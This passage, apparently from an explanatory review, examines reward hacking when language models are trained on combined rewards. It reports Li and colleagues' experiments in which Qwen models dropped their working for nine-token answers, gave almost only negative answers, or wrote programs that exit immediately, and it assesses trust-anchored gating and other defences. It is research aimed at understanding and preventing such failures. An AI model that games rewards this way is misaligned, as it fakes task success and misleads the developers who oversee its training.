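This is positive unless η or ρ equals 1. If η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, the shortcut succeeds at the main task 10 per cent of the time and a serious attempt 91 per cent of the time, but the shortcut has the higher average total reward, 1.10 against 1.01. Suppose the main task matters nine times as much as the easy one, so that the true reward is 0.9 times the main reward plus 0.1 times the easy one. The shortcut is then worth 0.19 and the serious attempt 0.83.

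Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average updates in this model always end with the system taking the shortcut, whatever it does at first. The proof covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one. In one calculation, the system initially makes a serious attempt 45 per cent of the time and takes the shortcut 5 per cent. Serious attempts become more common before the shortcut replaces them, so true reward rises and then falls, as it does when training overoptimizes a single flawed reward.

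### Brevity, negative answers and fast programs

Li and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems. In one experiment they combined a reward for correctness with a reward for answers under 200 tokens (words or parts of words). In another, they replaced the length reward with a reward for any negative answer. Only about 5 per cent of the problems had a negative solution, so this reward imitated a flaw in a grading program. A problem counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct.

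| Reward used in training | Brevity, Qwen3-4B: solved | Average length in tokens | Negative answers, Qwen3-1.7B: solved | Answers below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.6% | 497 | 14.0% | 0.7% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 48.1% | 3.6% |
| Equal average of the two | 22.0% | 9 | 2.6% | 99.9% |
| Correctness 0.9, other 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 4.0% | 99.9% |
| Lower of the two | 21.9% | 9 | 38.7% | 3.9% |
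| Constrained training | 22.2% | 9 | 3.5% | 99.9% |
| Trust-anchored gating | 58.1% | 175 | 49.4% | 3.3% |

With the brevity reward, most methods taught the model to state an answer without any working. The model still solved more problems than before training, but only about a third as many as when it was trained on correctness alone. The negative-answer reward did more damage, because almost every answer that earned it was wrong.

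Giving the second reward less weight did not reliably help, and GRPO's formula may explain why. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and two of them are brief. If brevity has a weight of 0.1, the brief answers get 0.1 and the rest get nothing. The group average is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so each brief answer has an advantage of 1.73. With a weight of 0.5, the differences from the average and the standard deviation are both five times as large, so the advantage is still 1.73. The weight therefore has no effect on problems that the model cannot yet solve. This is not the whole explanation, because a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation also failed when the two rewards had equal weights. And the 0.9 to 0.1 weighting did protect Qwen3-4B from the negative-answer reward, although it failed for the smaller model.

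If the model receives the lower of its rewards for correctness and brevity, it earns nothing for a short wrong answer or a long correct one. For example, a guess might be right one time in five, while a full solution is right half the time but exceeds the 200-token limit. The average reward is then 0.2 for guessing and zero for solving the problem. This discourages longer solutions that the model could later learn to shorten.

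Constrained training, adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues, also failed in both experiments. The method therefore does not always prevent one reward from displacing another, but this does not refute their original result, which came from different rewards and a different model.

Programming tasks gave similar results. Li and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-1.7B equally for passing tests and for finishing within 3 milliseconds, a limit too short for any correct program. After this training, 98 per cent of the model's programs exited almost at once, and it solved none of the test problems. When trained on correctness alone, it solved 32.5 per cent of them.

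### Trust-anchored gating

The defence proposed by Li and colleagues makes one reward, the anchor, a condition for earning any of the others. With correctness as the anchor and one additional reward, both equal to 0 or 1, the formula is:

training reward = correctness × (1 + λ × additional reward) ÷ (1 + λ)

If λ is 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer earns 0.5 and a correct short answer earns 1, so brevity raises the reward only when the answer is right. In the two-choice model, this rule makes GRPO settle on serious attempts, provided they sometimes succeed. In the brevity experiment, the rule cut the length of Qwen3-4B's answers by 44 per cent compared with training on correctness alone, while the share of problems solved fell by about 5 percentage points.

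Li and colleagues choose the anchor by first training a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps, then picking the reward that moved its copy least from the original. They reason that a reward with an easy exploit will quickly push the model into behaviour it almost never showed before, such as making every answer negative. In the mathematics experiments with Qwen models, the second reward moved the model between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did. The method selected correctness in every setting they tested.

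But Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement does not prove that a reward is trustworthy. A reward might cause little movement because it is hard to learn or because the original model already earns it. The method also assumes that one objective should come first, which may not suit a system that has to be both helpful and safe. The main reward in these experiments came from known answers or program tests. If that reward came instead from a reward model that overrated confident wrong answers, the formula would let those answers receive the additional rewards too.

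As with leptin and the gut signals, making many rewards depend on a single reward lets it control them all, but also means that a fault in that reward does more harm.

### More signals, saturating signals and protected signals

Adding a reward helps if answers that exploit the existing rewards score badly on the new one. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025), for example, combines a reward for correctness with penalties for hacking. Such penalties can discourage exploits the developer knows how to detect, but a model may still find others. The added reward can also become the easiest thing to pursue, as it did in Li's experiments.

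A reward that saturates, or stops increasing beyond some level, removes the incentive to push a measure to extremes, but it does not ensure that the model pursues anything else. Li's brevity reward was already saturated, since an answer of 9 tokens earned no more than one of 199. The model still abandoned most of the mathematics during training, because it could earn the full brevity reward without solving the problem. Saturation limits what a model can gain from one reward, but the rule for combining rewards determines whether the model can neglect the others.

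A protected signal is one whose accuracy training cannot easily reduce. Li's answer key was part of the reward, but the model could not change it or get a wrong number marked as correct. Everitt's safe states provide the same kind of protection. A developer can also leave a measure out of the reward and use it only to check the results, as Moskovitz and colleagues did with their quality score. That separation is easy to weaken, because they also used the score to choose thresholds, and in a further experiment a search procedure repeatedly adjusted the thresholds during a single training run to raise the score. Each adjustment selects for a high score, so a developer who relies on such a search needs another measure, unused in the search, to check whether quality itself has improved.
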